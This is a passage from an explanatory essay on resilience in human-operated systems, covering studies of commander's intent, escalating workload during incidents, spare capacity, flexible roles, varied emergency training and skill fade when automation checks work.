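A departure from a plan needs less explaining if people already know what the plan is for. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, studied this in organisations where a distant supervisor makes the plan and local actors carry it out. The supervisor sees the whole operation but few local details, while the local actors see their own part of it. When something unexpected happens, the supervisor needs a report from the local actors just when they are busiest.

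The US Army's remedy is a statement of intent, which explains what an operation is meant to achieve so that subordinates can pursue that goal when the plan fails. Shattuck and Woods tested how well this worked in four battalions. Each battalion commander wrote orders, including a statement of intent, for four company commanders, who then wrote their own orders. The researchers invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something blocked the company's mission, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly easily and had to decide what to do next.

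The battalion commanders said how they would expect each company to respond to a set of surprises. The company commanders then worked through the same surprises aloud on video, and the battalion commanders judged whether the responses matched their expectations.

| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Matched the commander's intent | 11 |
| Matched by coincidence, after misreading the situation | 3 |
| Accepted by the commander, but really a different decision | 3 |
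| Did not match | 15 |

The battalion commanders counted 17 matches out of 32, while the researchers counted 11, or 34 percent. Successful company commanders first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were, then referred to the statement of intent and considered neighbouring units. Unsuccessful ones generally did not mention the intent. Some kept to their assigned mission even when a nearby event threatened the whole operation, and others would not act until they had more information.

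The low figure is a reason not to assume that a written statement has communicated anything. But the study did not include battalions without written statements, so it can't show how much the statements help. It also treated the battalion commander's answer as correct, although a company commander might sometimes have had a better idea.

According to Military Review (2000), the company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the data did not suggest that those with more time did better. The wording of a commander's intent may matter more than time spent working together. One brigade commander wrote a long statement that gave every unit a task, which left subordinates little to fall back on if they could not complete them. When a subordinate asked for clarification, the commander named the one job that had to succeed for another unit to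 get through, arguably a clearer statement of intent.

Too little control also causes trouble. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave brigade commanders a target and a direction and told them not to ask for more men or weapons. He later wrote that the army's "capacity for misadventure" was limitless. During one battle, an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

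An article in *Military Review* proposes turning the experiment into training. A deputy writes three to five surprise scenarios, records how the commander and each subordinate would respond, and then plays the recordings to the whole group. Participants can then discover that they mean different things by a word such as "delay" before they have to act on it. The exercise requires little more than a video camera and some time, and it would also suit a hospital ward or the laundry.

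### How trouble creates work

People who agree on the purpose may still run out of time to pursue it. Woods and Patterson (2000) propose an escalation principle in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*. As a problem spreads through a system, people have more to think about and more colleagues to coordinate with, and badly designed tools become a heavier burden.

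In their example, a ground controller noticed several minutes into a space shuttle launch that hydraulic fluid was dropping in one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units. The controllers quickly calculated that the leak was too slow to require abandoning the launch. They then had to inform the flight director, protect the equipment and find out more about the leak, all before the shuttle reached orbit. They decided to shut down the power units in a different order to help diagnose the leak, and told the astronauts. Soon the engineers who had designed the units and the controllers of other affected systems wanted information. Meetings followed about the shuttle's return to Earth and its planned docking with the Mir space station.

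Mission control had ways to keep this extra work manageable. Controllers shared audio channels, so they could overhear updates to the flight director without needing a separate briefing. Staff on call studied the mission before anything went wrong, so they avoided part of the difficulty Bainbridge described for standby operators.

A tool can reduce an operator's average workload but add work at the busiest time. Suppose it saves four minutes an hour during seven quiet hours but takes up 15 minutes of the one busy hour. The operator saves 13 minutes over the shift but loses a quarter of the hour that matters most. Woods and Patterson found this pattern in expert systems that explained a diagnosis only after reaching it. By then the operators were dealing with new events, and they often ignored the explanation.

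Researchers could test the principle by giving crews the same tool during a simple fault and a spreading one, and measuring how much of their attention it takes each time. Woods and Patterson rely instead on incidents that researchers observed in simulators and at work, which show that the pattern occurs but not how often. A tool that filters out irrelevant alarms might instead become more helpful as trouble spreads.

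### Reserves and neighbours

If the extra work keeps growing, a team reaches saturation, when it has no capacity left for anything new. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) uses the term "graceful extensibility" for the ability to stretch further at this point, and treats it as the opposite of brittleness. A team can stretch by drawing on a reserve or getting help from its neighbours.

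Help takes time to arrive, so a team has to ask for it before reaching capacity. A manager who waits for proof that help is needed will call too late. Suppose a hospital ward has 20 beds, four more patients arrive each hour than leave, and extra staff need an hour to open another room. The manager must call the staff by the time 16 beds are full. If eight more patients arrive each hour than leave, the manager must call by the time 12 beds are full, when the ward still seems to be coping.

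Woods (2018) also argues in another essay that the ability to change a plan has to exist before anyone needs it. During the surge, the ward can't train nurses or arrange to share beds with its neighbours. Even with an arrangement in place, neighbours can't help if the same event has filled their own beds, just as Waymo's remote staff could not help one another during the blackout.

Some of the theory's claims, such as that every team has limits that something will eventually exceed, are hard to test because they are hard to deny. The theory also makes predictions that could fail. Teams that ask for help earlier should collapse less often in the same surge, and teams that have cut spare capacity to improve routine efficiency should get worse more abruptly. Researchers could test both predictions in simulators by varying the amount of spare capacity and the delay before help arrives. Case histories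 are weaker evidence, because someone who knows that a system collapsed can usually find a limit it had reached.

Resilience is also hard to measure. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, list several competing definitions of resilience in engineering and find no agreed way to measure recovery. Engineers often use the time a system takes to return to normal. By that measure, a laundry that loses a pump and washes slowly for a month has done badly, even if slowing down was the best response available.

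### Who could do which work

Colleagues often help by taking on unfamiliar work. Naikar and Elix draw on field studies of organisations that allow this. US Navy aircraft carriers have a strict formal hierarchy, but during complex operations lower-ranking sailors make critical decisions without approval if they have the relevant information. No document specifies when this happens or who takes which role.

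In the fire department, the first captain to arrive takes command and fills other positions as crews arrive. Senior officers may defer to a junior colleague who knows more about the problem, though formal ranks do not change. If the approach isn't working, the team withdraws and regroups. Surgical teams agree on only a general division of work before an operation. If the circulating nurse is busy, for example, the anaesthetist may help the scrub nurse.

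Designing for one division of work may make such changes difficult. Naikar and Elix instead propose a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which maps who could do what. It excludes only the options that the limits on the work prevent, such as giving someone a task they lack the skill or legal authority to do. A simplified version for the laundry might look like this.

| Work | Operator | Mechanic | Automatic controller |
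|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the flows with the level | Yes | Only with readings at the tank | Yes |
| Look for a puddle | Only by leaving the control room | Yes | No |
| Ask the laundry to use less water | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switch off the heater | Yes | Yes, at the wall | Yes |

If a network fault cuts off both the control room and the controller, the mechanic can switch off the heater and speak to the laundry staff, but can't check the water balance. The designer might therefore put gauges on the tank and teach the mechanic the subtraction. The main attraction of using one diagram is that it guides the display, the division of work and the training together. If different people designed these separately, the mechanic might get the training without the gauges.

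Naikar and Elix left it to later research to validate the diagram and find out whether industry could use it. The field studies show that carrier crews, fire crews and surgeons reorganise their work, and the observers thought this helped, but the studies did not compare these teams with similar ones that kept fixed roles. These teams also practise together constantly, so a group of strangers with the same freedom might get in one another's way.

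### Practising without knowing what comes next

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but often know which one is coming. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested the effect of this predictability on 18 airline pilots, using three events that airlines must include in training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced every event both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form, as it might occur on a real flight.

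The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when events came in their familiar form, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same events came unexpectedly. They had practised what to do but had seldom had to recognise the event first, so their skill transferred poorly even to a new version of a familiar event. The experiment assessed existing training and did not test an improved kind.

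In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise dealing with failures that made an aircraft hard to control, in a simulator of a type largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised the failures in a predictable order with little variation, while the other ten practised the same failures in a varied, less predictable way. All of them then faced a surprise scenario in which they had to apply what they had learned.

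The varied group took longer to identify failures during practice but understood the surprise scenario better and performed better in it. An instructor who judged the two methods by progress during practice would therefore have chosen the less effective one. Two further tests checked whether the varied group had simply grown used to surprises or become better at handling the aircraft, and found no significant difference between the groups.

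This is encouraging evidence that skills can transfer to a new situation, but each group had only ten pilots, and the surprise scenario required knowledge that the practice had covered. The result therefore supports varied training for events related to known ones, but it is weaker evidence that such training would help with an event as novel as the one on United flight 232.

Nuclear operators face a similar gap in severe accidents, in which the core overheats beyond what the plant was designed for. Guidance is less detailed, readings are less reliable, and authority may pass from the control room to people elsewhere. Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994), in *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, wrote 12 such scenarios to identify the mental skills crews would need. They divided the work into monitoring the plant, interpreting its state, working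 out the consequences, planning, acting, and using the results to revise their understanding.

They then reviewed 19 training techniques and identified what the effective ones had in common. Trainees work on the task itself, with enough support that they can eventually do all of it. They judge their own work against a model of expert performance, and the instructor keeps the mental workload manageable. For the leaking tank, an expert might say, "The level should be rising faster than this," and explain why. Trainees would then try a different fault and compare their reasoning with the expert's. The report is a sensible basis for designing a course, but it did not test whether crews trained this way handle severe accidents better.

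### Skill that has to last

Skills learned in training fade, and good automation removes the everyday work that would maintain them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this concern of Bainbridge's mathematically. In the model, an automated checker and human reviewers both look for errors, such as software faults. The organisation decides how much practice to pay for, knowing that the reviewers' skill fades without it.

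A better checker leaves fewer errors for the reviewers to catch, so an hour of practice prevents fewer errors while the checker is working. The organisation therefore pays for less practice. The table gives results from Gan and Gan's numerical illustration.

| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

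The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill, and the better checker still lowers its expected costs. But someone who relies on the reviewers as a safeguard would badly overestimate how much they could catch on the first day of a failure. The organisation starts retraining at once, and the gap between the two cases narrows to six percentage points within ten periods.

The longer training takes to help, the more spare skill reviewers need when the checker fails. Suppose they lose 10 percent of their skill each month and new training takes four months to help. Just before the training takes effect, they will have had three monthly losses. To still have the skill the job requires at that point, they must start with 1 / 0.9³ = 1.37 times as much, or 37 percent extra.

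Evidence from real doctors and pilots points the same way but is less precise. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at several medical centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but the patients or the doctors' effort could also have changed. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did.

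Some regulators already require practice. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules set an amount of practice, which is easy to check, but an operator could work seven quiet shifts without diagnosing anything. Tests of unaided performance better show whether operators and pilots have kept their skills.

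The model deals with a known type of error and a checker whose failure is obvious to everyone. Unforeseen events are harder to prepare for because nobody knows which skills they will require. Varied practice and a general understanding of how the system works seem the best preparation, but the right amount is harder to calculate.

### What reserves and discretion cost

Gan and Gan's model also estimates the cost of requiring reviewers to always be able to catch at least half of the errors without the checker. With the less informative checkers, the requirement adds no cost because the reviewers are already good enough. With the most informative one, it raises total costs by about 15 percent. As a stopgap in an emergency, reviewers can instead flag doubtful work more readily. If false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent, they catch 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent with no extra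 skill. Someone then has to deal with the false alarms when the organisation is already short of help.

Spare staff are harder to justify. If a standby operator costs £60,000 a year, the post pays for itself by preventing one £3 million accident every 50 years. But nobody can say how often an unforeseen event will occur, and after ten years without one the post will look like waste. A manager can make a better case by citing events that are certain to happen, such as illness, busy days and equipment repairs, and treating protection against surprises as an additional benefit.

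Giving people discretion costs less but can do more harm. Paglioni and colleagues warn that flexibility can make a system less reliable if it adds complexity, and Dayan's brigades had so much freedom that they failed to coordinate. In a book based on a 2022 seminar, FonCSI describes how French-speaking safety specialists distinguish *sécurité réglée*, safety through design and rules, from *sécurité gérée*, safety through the expertise of people on the spot. An organisation needs both and can decide which should prevail for each action. The laundry's operator could be allowed to stop a pump for five minutes, because restarting it is easy, but required to phone before draining the tank, because that affects everyone who uses the water.

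The phone call works only if someone who understands the tank is free to answer it. A standby operator could take the call, and could also cover the control room on ordinary days while colleagues practise on the simulator.
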